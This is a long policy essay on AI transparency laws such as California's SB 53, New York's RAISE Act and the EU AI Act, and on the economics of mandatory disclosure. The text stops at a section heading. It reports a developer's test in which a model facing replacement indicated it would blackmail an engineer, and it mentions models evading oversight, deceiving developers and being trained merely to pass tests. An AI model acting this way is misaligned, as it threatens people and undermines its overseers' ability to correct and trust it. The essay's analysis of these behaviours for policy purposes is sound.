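# AI transparency requirements: what they do for individual choice, credible commitment and public criticism, and where they fall short

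## What the disclosure rules require and what they are meant to achieve

An AI transparency requirement legally requires a company that develops AI models to tell the public or a government body about those models or how it manages their risks. American developers decided for themselves what to publish about the dangers of their most capable systems until September 2025, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act imposes related duties. These laws require a developer to describe what it does about severe risks and to report certain failures. In California and Illinois, the developer must also act as it has described. The laws mostly let developers decide which safeguards to install and how much risk to accept.

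The system card that Anthropic released with its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 shows the kind of information that disclosure can provide. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. This one described an experiment in which researchers let one model learn that a newer version would soon replace it and that the engineer managing the switch was having an extramarital affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer.

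A bank choosing an AI supplier could respond to the blackmail test result by taking its business elsewhere, although it could not learn from one company's card whether competing models behave any better. A university researcher could repeat the experiment and dispute its design. Someone who had read Anthropic's earlier promises about testing could check whether the company had kept them. A legislature could treat the result as a reason to act, and something like this happened in California. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis for a September hearing on the bill, cites the test as evidence that some models can evade human oversight, at least in the laboratory.

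### The documents and who receives them

A safety framework describes a company's general procedure for assessing severe risks and for responding when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example that predates the law. A transparency report covers a single new model at release. SB 53 expressly allows developers to meet this requirement with a system card, and they often do. A model spec states how a developer intends its models to behave, for instance which requests they should refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such documents, but SB 53 does not require them to. An incident report tells a government office about a single failure, such as a theft of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) that leads to someone's injury.

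In California, developers must publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as do summaries of the risks from internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model within the company. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets citizens request government documents, so customers and outside researchers have no right to see them. The Office must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on incidents, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. The first is due on January 1, 2027.

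### What SB 53 requires

The law, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

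Its subject is narrow too. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring decision or harm to one chatbot user falls outside the definition, and so does risk from information that anyone could find in similar form without an AI model.

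A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use, such as a model circumventing oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these matters. The company picks its own thresholds, but because it has a legal duty to comply with its framework, the state can penalize it for ignoring them.

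The company can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new text with a justification. A developer may therefore lawfully weaken a safeguard if it discloses the change and gives a reason, and the public may learn of the change up to a month later.

Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they make a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. Smaller frontier developers need only give a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They do not have to disclose the underlying tests.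 According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators removed requirements to disclose testing as they narrowed the bill.

Developers may redact text when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

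A developer publishes a transparency report only when it releases a model, but it can use the model internally well before then. To cover this interval, SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they communicate to the state.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury after unauthorized access to model weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth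 is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It requires no harm, but deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. Anthropic's blackmail experiment would therefore not have been reportable, and the public would still have had to learn about it from the system card.

Employees may be the only people able to compare what a company publishes with what it does. SB 53 protects staff responsible for safety risks who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them or use contracts to silence them. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give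 whoever uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Late amendments removed contractors from the protected group, so outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) do not have this protection.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, about compliance with their own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the statute, thought the ban gave companies a new reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk. The reply was that companies can't avoid the subject altogether, because the law requires them to produce frameworks and risk summaries. That is true of the formal documents, but a cautious lawyer could still advise companies not to discuss the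 subject in interviews and blog posts.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The amount depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and much less for the best-known developers.

### How California settled on disclosure

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a far more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to hire independent auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models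 "could give the public a false sense of security", and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

Newsom then commissioned a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency about developers' risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The group drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers also know the most about the risks of their products, the group argued, and policy suffers if they withhold that information. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in New York and Michigan were also moving away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

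While the legislature was considering SB 53, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a "Secure Development Framework", certify that they were following it, and publish a system card for each model summarizing tests, results and mitigations. It suggested thresholds such as annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. Leading companies were already doing much of this voluntarily, but Anthropic argued that a law would prevent them from withdrawing the disclosures as models become more powerful, and that the information would help policymakers judge whether stricter rules are needed. It also wanted the law to forbid lying about compliance, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. SB 53 is stricter in that a company violates the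 law by breaking its framework, even if it never claims to have followed it.

Anthropic supported the final bill, arguing in its letter to the legislature that without a common legal duty, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and many civil society groups and unions joined them. The technology industry groups Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless amended. They objected that a paperwork error could cost $1 million, that spies and criminals would target the reports to the state, and that a revenue threshold misses small companies with dangerous models. Newsom's own working group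 had also cautioned against such thresholds, naming the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law but argued for a single federal one.

The critics won substantial concessions. The Assembly committee reported that, to address their concerns, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and moved assessments of internal use from public disclosure to confidential reporting. The Senate approved the resulting bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

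### The other laws

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the public receives | What government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 1, 2026 | Safety framework and changes to it; transparency report for each new model | Incidents within 15 days (24 hours if life is at imminent risk); summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, in force from January 1, 2027 | Safety framework | Incidents within 72 hours (24 hours if life is at imminent risk) |
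| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Signed July 2026, in force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Safety framework; transparency reports; redacted audit report | Incidents within 72 hours (24 hours if life is at imminent risk); audit report; registration details |
| AB 2013, California | In force since January 1, 2026 | Documentation of training data | No regular report |
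| AI Act and Code of Practice, European Union | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Summary of training data | Safety frameworks, model reports and serious incidents, to the AI Office |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as the tougher of the first two state laws. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 carried fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version, with the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law, after pressure from the technology industry. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendment to March 27, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the penalty cap at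 $1 million per violation. The law kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Pozza, Scott and White single out as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Incident reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department may share them with other agencies and must produce its own annual report from 2028.

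Illinois copied most of SB 53 and added to it. According to the National Law Review, the Illinois law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, creates a register of large frontier developers from 2027, and requires an independent third party to audit each large developer every year from 2028. California had dropped the audit requirement. California's AB 2013 requires the developer of any generative AI system released since 2022 and offered to Californians to post documentation about the data used to train it, whatever the company's size and whether or not anyone considers the system dangerous.

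The European rules cover more models, because the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. But they make much less information public. Developers publish a summary of their training data. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to show compliance, they send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. Brookings judged California more aggressive on public disclosure. The AI Office may therefore hold documents that European customers cannot read, and unlike them it has legal powers to ask for more.

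*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared these laws with the bills that failed. The more ambitious American proposals did not pass, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that the similar state laws could amount to a national standard in practice, since a developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state.

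Congress could still displace all of these state laws, and SB 53 provides that it will not apply where federal law preempts it. No such statute existed in early December 2026, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that lawmakers and industry were still arguing over whether there should be one. In December 2025 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to form a task force for contesting states' AI laws. The order also made a state ineligible for part of the federal funding for broadband if its AI laws were "onerous". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop the laws in California, New York or Illinois. A Utah disclosure bill much like SB 53 failed in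 the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of the three state laws. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would replace this ban with a minimum standard, so states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. No full text had appeared by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026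 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), considered it unclear what form their AI legislation would take.

### Three claims about what disclosure achieves

The case for all these laws rests on three claims, and each depends on a different chain of people.

One aim of disclosure is to help people choose. Anthropic's proposal is meant to let the public and policymakers tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones, and the opening findings of SB 53 list competition among the benefits of transparency. The relevant readers are customers, investors and job applicants, or the advisers they rely on. They must prefer the safer developer, have one to turn to, and act on that preference. They must also move enough money or talent, or threaten to, that other developers find it worthwhile to become safer. A few customers cancelling their subscriptions after reading the Claude card would not have been enough.

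Another claim is that disclosure makes commitments checkable. A company that has published the level of danger at which it will delay a release can be held to it. But readers also need adherence evidence, meaning information that shows whether the developer does what its document describes. Someone, whether an employee, a competitor, an auditor or the Attorney General, has to compare that evidence with the promise, and someone has to impose consequences for a breach. If the claim is right, the developer keeps its promise even when it would gain from breaking it, because it expects others to notice. Its competitors may then feel safer holding back as well. SB 53 provides for the published promise and a fine for breaking it, but for evidence of adherence it relies mainly on the developer's own summaries and on staff who speak up.

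The third claim is that disclosure enables criticism. This requires the fewest readers, since one competent person who finds a flaw in a test can tell everyone else. Researchers, journalists, rival developers and legislative staff are the ones who find mistakes and make them public. It is then up to the developer to fix the test or the safeguard, or up to a legislature to change the rules. The Assembly staff who cited the blackmail experiment had read a disclosure and used it to argue for a law. The resulting law requires more disclosure but no particular safeguard against blackmail.

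In each case, the final step depends on someone whom the law does not require to act. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but it has no duty to intervene, and customers and critics have no duties under the law. The California Legislature acknowledged a similar limit in its findings, writing that it aimed to increase transparency but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

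## Theory: when disclosure lets people choose better

Economists have an old objection to laws that force companies to publish information about their products. If buyers value the information, good companies will publish it voluntarily, buyers will think badly of companies that don't, and the law will add only paperwork. The objection applies to the claim that AI disclosure helps people choose, which also appears in the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* gives more informed consumer choices as a reason for helping people understand how an AI system works.

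### Why good sellers disclose without a law

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If he claims that the box holds "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by claiming at least seven. If he makes no claim, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may withhold any of them but may not misreport them.

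Economists call this process unraveling. Suppose five companies sell products with qualities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, so a company that proves a quality of 80 gets 80. Buyers cannot tell the silent companies apart, so they pay each one the average quality of the silent group.

| Round | Silent companies | Price of a silent company's product | Companies that then disclose |
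|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | None |

At first, every product sells for 60. The companies whose products are worth 80 and 100 are selling them for less than that, so they disclose. The company at 60 gets 60 either way, so it has no reason to disclose yet. Once the top two have disclosed, the average value of the rest falls to 40, and the company at 60 loses 20 by staying silent. When it discloses, the average falls to 30, so the company at 40 discloses too. Buyers then know that the one silent company's product is worth 20, so that company gets 20 whether it discloses or not.

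This requires only a law against lying. Grossman concluded that the government has no reason to compel disclosure where it costs nothing, but he told readers to treat that conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly.

### When a law adds something

Suppose now that proving quality costs 15, for testing the product and writing up the results. The companies at 80 and 100 still disclose in the first round, because they keep 65 and 85 after the cost and would get only 60 by staying silent. The company at 60 discloses in the second round, because it keeps 45 and would get 40 by staying silent. The company at 40 would keep only 25 by disclosing but would get 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent alongside the company at 20, and the unraveling stops. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, report the general result that only sellers above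 some threshold of quality disclose when disclosure is costly.

A law could force the last two companies to disclose, at a combined cost of 30. Buyers as a group would save nothing, because they were already paying 30 apiece for products worth 30 on average. In the economist Boyan Jovanovic's model, which Dranove and Jin summarize, a mandate is wasteful for society when cost is the only reason companies stay silent. The case for a mandate is stronger if companies can improve their products. Without the law, the company at 20 earns nothing extra by raising its quality to 40 unless buyers notice, because it can stay silent and sell at 30 either way. With the law, it would gain 20.

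A mandate does much more when buyers are naive. Suppose disclosure is free again, but buyers always take silence to mean 60, the average of all five companies, however many have already disclosed. The companies at 80 and 100 disclose as before. The company at 60 would gain nothing by disclosing, and the companies at 40 and 20 would lose, so all three stay silent. Buyers then pay 180 for three products that are worth 120. The two worst companies also have no reason to improve unless they can get above 60. A law that made all five disclose would save buyers 60 and reward every point of improvement.

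### How well AI models fit the assumptions

The buyers in Grossman's model can count the apples after they have paid. A business that buys access to an AI model can similarly check ordinary performance, for instance by counting the errors the model makes in the company's own invoices, but it cannot easily check a developer's claim that the model gives no useful help with a biological weapon. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk supplies part of what the theory needs, but the ban works only if someone can discover the falsehood. Vague claims are even harder to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" could mean anything. A developer's claim to have released "our safest model yet" is vague in the same way. Unraveling should therefore lead developers to disclose more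 about speed and accuracy than about severe risks.

Grossman showed that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is hard to prove. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for winning and $1,000 for losing does not need to explain her record in detail. A developer could likewise promise to compensate a customer for faulty output. A warranty against catastrophe would be worth much less, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns and most victims would have no contract with it.

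The sellers in the example also know their own quality, while an AI developer may not know what its model can do. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one, so they think better of a silent seller than they should. SB 53's mandatory risk summaries prevent large developers from saying nothing, but the developers still choose which tests to run. According to Dranove and Jin, theorists have shown that a duty to disclose findings can discourage sellers from looking for them. For example, a drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects might run fewer studies.

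Readers must also know enough to be suspicious of silence. A person who has never heard of a system card will not wonder why a developer left something out of one, and even an expert may not know which experiments a developer has run. Milgrom stated that his result requires buyers to detect withholding, as if they could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Unraveling is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's voluntary publication of its blackmail experiment, because customers would not have known that anything was missing if the company had kept the experiment to itself. Anthropic must have had some other reason, such as wanting to be known for candor or to influence policy.

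The assumption that fits AI worst is that products differ along one scale that everybody understands. A model may reliably refuse dangerous chemistry questions and still deceive its users more often than a competitor. And because developers design their own tests, a 5% failure rate in one system card and a 10% rate in another may not measure the same thing. Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, recalls that American senators had suggested a "nutritional label" for AI, but a regulator who combined everything into a single grade would have to decide how much weight to give deception relative to dangerous chemistry. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, advise governments to look for another policy where no agreed measures exist or where nobody can communicate the risk clearly. By that standard, disclosure suits ordinary performance better than catastrophic risk, at least until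 developers use the same tests.

Finally, the basic theory ignores strategy among rivals, which matters for AI because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Dranove and Jin describe work showing that two competitors may both keep quiet even when disclosure is free, because buyers who could compare their quality would also bargain harder over price. A whole industry can also have an interest in keeping quiet. Even makers of less harmful cigarettes had little wish to discuss long-term harm, because the subject put people off smoking altogether. An AI developer with a good safety record might similarly hesitate to advertise it if doing so would remind customers that models can be dangerous.

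A mandate can overcome that hesitation and make companies pay for disclosures they would not have found worthwhile. It does not by itself make readers skeptical or results comparable.

### From information to response

Unraveling is a theory about what sellers publish. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen American and international disclosure policies, describes an "action cycle" that follows publication, in which users receive information and change what they do, and disclosers then notice the change and alter their products or practices. For the policy to succeed, users have to factor the information into their routine decisions, and disclosers have to do the same with users' responses.

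Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize patients' notes. For disclosure to help it choose, its staff must first think the safety information is worth having. They won't if they believe they already know enough, or if only one supplier works with the hospital's records system. The format and timing of the information must also suit how the hospital buys software. SB 53 does fairly well on timing, since transparency reports come out with the models, but a hospital that signs a three-year contract may see later reports only when it can no longer choose. The staff must also understand the information well enough to connect it with their decision. They can learn little about errors in a discharge letter from a result about blackmail in a fictional office.

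Fung and colleagues found that disclosure often fails on this last point. Since 1983, federal rules have required American employers to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals. In one study they cite, workers could understand only about 60% of the sheets' contents.

If the hospital chooses a safer competitor, the developer it rejected has to notice and work out why. It might wrongly blame its price. Fung and colleagues observe that a food company can make the same mistake when it blames a competitor's advertising for a fall in cereal sales that nutrition labels caused. The developer must also lose enough business to care, and be able to respond. Car makers could not respond quickly to rollover ratings because designing a new car took three to four years. An AI developer can change some safeguards much faster, but a behavior that arises in training may be harder to remove.

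Even a completed cycle can fail to achieve the policy's goal. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read a nutrition label and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, so the label changes behavior without reducing heart disease. Similarly, a developer could respond to a bad test result by training its model to pass that test without changing the underlying tendency. Dranove and Jin describe a related danger, that sellers may invest in the aspects of quality the law makes them report and cut back on the rest.

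Companies often act before customers do, which makes the chain somewhat less fragile. Fung and colleagues note that managers who care about market share or reputation may try to predict the public's reaction and improve their products in advance. A developer might fix a fault because it doesn't want to describe it in a system card, even if hardly any customers would have read the card. But the developer still has to believe that somebody would react, and it may stop believing that after publishing several unflattering cards without consequences.

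Belief of that kind can take a long time to form, and SB 53 has required AI disclosure for one year. Graham points to American financial reporting, which began with laws of 1933 and 1934 that set no standard format and left out railroads and banks. Investors came to support its expansion, accountants, auditors and rating agencies acquired a stake in it, and Congress strengthened it after successive crises.

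### Too much to read, and who reads it instead

The best-known attack on this approach is *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argue that a single disclosure can be too long and technical for the people who receive it, and that even short ones pile up. Someone who conscientiously read every contract term, consent form and privacy notice would have time for little else. Many people do not want to study a decision at all and would rather have advice than data. Lawmakers keep mandating disclosure because it is cheap and few people oppose it. In Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view, simplifying the forms does not help much because the subject itself is still complicated.

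The criticism is plausible for ordinary users of AI. Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, warns that people often do not know what information they want about AI and lack the background to interpret what they get, and that long disclosures can bury the details that matter. Broad laws can make this worse. Grossman described how companies issuing shares feared that disappointed buyers would sue them over omissions, so they disclosed so much that buyers struggled to find what was relevant.

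Milgrom also showed that when a customer can absorb only a few of the available facts, the seller reports the most favorable ones. Suppose a developer has run ten safety tests and a customer has time to read about three. The developer presents its three best scores, say 95, 92 and 90. A skeptical customer will conclude that the other seven scores are no higher than 90, but cannot tell whether they are 89 or 12. She avoids overrating the model but still cannot compare it with another one.

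The usual reply is that most people don't need to read the documents themselves. Few mortgage applicants look at the lending data that American banks must publish, but Fung and colleagues found that community organizations and federal regulators used it to challenge discrimination. Investors likewise rely on brokers and analysts to read company accounts. For AI, a journalist can report an alarming passage in a system card, and a large business can employ someone to question developers about their tests before it signs a contract. An insurer that covers hospitals against software errors has a financial stake in which model each hospital uses, and it can study a system card once and use what it learns to set thousands of premiums.

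Such readers may need to influence most of the market before a below-average company discloses. In the example of the five companies with free disclosure, suppose some purchases now go through skeptical experts, who pay silent companies their average quality, and the rest go to naive buyers, who pay 60 for silence. Any number of experts is enough to make the company at 60 disclose, because silence now earns it less than 60 on average. If all the companies start out silent, the company at 40 discloses only once experts handle more than two-thirds of the purchases. When they handle half, for example, they pay it 30 for silence and the naive buyers pay it 60, so it averages 45 by staying silent and would get 40 by disclosing.

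Business buyers might reach such a share for some models, but are unlikely to for a chatbot used mainly by private individuals. Those individuals would need experts to advise them or negotiate for them. When these intermediaries have little influence, users have to rely more on the law.

Raters can also have interests of their own. Dranove and Jin discuss bond rating agencies, which charge the companies whose bonds they rate and so have a motive to be generous. Competition between raters does not reliably help, because a seller can shop around for the most generous one. Charging readers instead of sellers avoids that conflict but makes it harder to raise revenue, because people can often infer a rater's opinion without paying for it, for instance from the queue outside a well-reviewed restaurant. An outside evaluator that depends on an AI developer for early access to its models could come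 under the same pressure to be generous, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

The intermediary reply still answers much of the overload critique, because the public need not read the disclosures as long as some competent people with the right incentives do. This is a reason to give those people detailed material, even if the material is then less readable for everyone else.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

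Everything so far assumes that better choices by buyers would produce the right amount of safety. That is reasonable for harms that fall on the buyer. A parent who learns that a chatbot gives bad advice to teenagers can protect her child by picking another one. A hospital that rejects an error-prone model protects its own patients and avoids lawsuits.

A catastrophe is different because it would also harm people who had bought nothing. Economists call such a harm an externality. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the customers of a more careful developer fall ill along with everyone else. Switching suppliers gives a buyer almost no protection, so a selfish buyer, even if fully informed, has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to cause a disaster.

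Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. It would lower the expected damage by $10 million, so society ought to want it. But if the developer's customers would suffer only 5% of the damage, the safeguard is worth just $500,000 to them. They will not collectively pay enough extra to cover its cost, however clearly the system card describes the danger. Even $500,000 is optimistic, since each customer would prefer the others to pay.

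Buyers' interests partly overlap with the public's. A bank does not want a model that blackmails its staff, and a tendency to deceive or coerce people would also make a model dangerous if it escaped human control. A developer that removed the tendency to please the bank would also benefit the public. With weapons, the overlap nearly disappears. Most customers gain nothing when a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, and a legitimate biologist may find the refusals irritating. She could use the published results to find a model that refuses less, and so could a terrorist. Fung and colleagues warn that disclosure works badly when users' goals conflict with the policy's. Their starkest example is the American laws that make the addresses of released sex offenders public. Some people have used the addresses to harass and even kill the offenders.

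Weil and colleagues include externalities among the problems that governments try to reduce through disclosure. Where the remedy depends on a collective response, as with pollution, they look to third parties who can act through politics and other channels outside the market. Disclosure may well help with catastrophic risk in the same way, but people will have to respond through those channels rather than through what they buy.

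### What employees, investors and voters can do

Employees can leave or complain. Fung and colleagues found that workers facing hazardous chemicals could often do neither effectively, because they had few other jobs to go to and little influence over management. A researcher with rare skills is in a much stronger position at an AI company, which may notice her departure more than the loss of a thousand subscribers. Applicants can compare companies' published safety frameworks before accepting a job, while current employees can use them mainly as a standard to hold the company to. But employees' own interests are mixed, because an employee who owns shares profits when the company grows quickly and bears only a tiny part of the harm from any catastrophe.

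Investors had the most powerful response in the cases that Fung and colleagues studied. Share prices affect what a public company pays for capital and often what its executives earn, so managers watch investors. But investors read disclosures for threats to their own money. SB 53's penalties are too small to worry them, and limited liability means that shareholders cannot lose more than they put in, even if the damage is many times larger. A pension fund with holdings across the economy has more reason for concern, because a disaster caused by one developer would hurt its other investments. But it would need enough votes or allies to change that developer's behavior.

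Voters come closest to matching the people who would bear the harm, and they can support rules that bind every developer at once. Elections are a crude way to respond because a candidate's position on AI comes bundled with positions on taxes and schools. They also exclude people in other countries who would suffer from a catastrophe. But voters can use information that is nearly worthless to customers. California's incident summaries omit company names, so they cannot help a customer choose a safer supplier, but a voter can still use them to judge whether the whole industry needs stricter rules.

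## Theory: when publication makes commitments credible and criticism effective

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued. Nobody would lend money to a company they could not take to court, because its promise to repay would be worthless. He also pointed out that the secret ballot prevents voters from selling their votes, because they cannot prove to a buyer how they voted.

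An AI developer that publishes a safety framework but lets nobody check its conduct is much like that voter. It may sincerely intend to hold back a dangerous model, but a competitor has no reason to rely on that, even if it would hold back too if it could. SB 53 gives large developers something like Schelling's right to be sued, because California's Attorney General can sue them for breaking their own frameworks. The value of that right depends on what a breach would cost the developer and how likely anyone is to discover it.

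### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a developer has promised to finish certain tests before it releases a model, and the tests are running late. Let *B* be what it would gain by releasing the model anyway, *p* the chance that somebody discovers the breach and penalizes it, *F* the fine, and *L* the value of the customers, staff and contracts it would then lose. A developer that cares only about money keeps its promise when

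*B* < *p*(*F* + *L*).

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue, or about $769 million a week. If the tests need one more week and the delay would cost 1% of that week's revenue, *B* is $7.7 million. Let *p* be 0.3 and *F* be $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation. To deter a breach, the fine and the lost business must then add up to more than $25.6 million, so *L* must exceed about $25 million. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the company's annual revenue, and a single large customer could be worth as much. The fine hardly matters, because even if the state were certain to collect it, it would by itself deter only breaches worth less than $1 million.

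The promise is much harder to sustain if the delay is longer or a breach is harder to detect. The table shows how much business the developer must expect to lose from a breach for it to keep its word, again with a fine of $1 million.

| Cost of the delay (*B*) | *p* = 0.03 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.7 million (one week, 1% of revenue) | $255 million | $25 million | $7.5 million |
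| $154 million (four weeks, 5% of revenue) | $5.1 billion | $512 million | $170 million |

Disclosure works mainly by raising *p*. If *p* rises from 0.03 to 0.3, the loss needed to keep the developer honest falls to about a tenth, even if the fine and customers' concern for safety stay the same.

A breach costs the developer nothing unless somebody notices it and persuades others that it happened, and those others respond. The Attorney General needs proof that would hold up in court, while a customer can leave on suspicion alone, so *p* is usually higher for lost business than for fines. Protecting employees who speak up raises *p*. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that a company's statements are more believable when its staff can safely expose a false one.

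*B* also changes over time, and is probably largest when the promise matters most. The same article quotes Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, who expected companies to break their safety policies "at least in spirit" if AI became highly dangerous within a few years, because she thought they would not have time to prepare suitable safeguards. Keeping its promise would then delay a company by months, perhaps with a competitor about to overtake it. If the company also expected to be far ahead by the time anyone found out it had broken the promise, it might not worry much about *L*.

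Publication can also lower *B*. A developer that waits four weeks loses fewer customers if its competitors wait too. But it has to believe that they will, so their promises must also be credible.

### Promises that are vague or easy to rewrite

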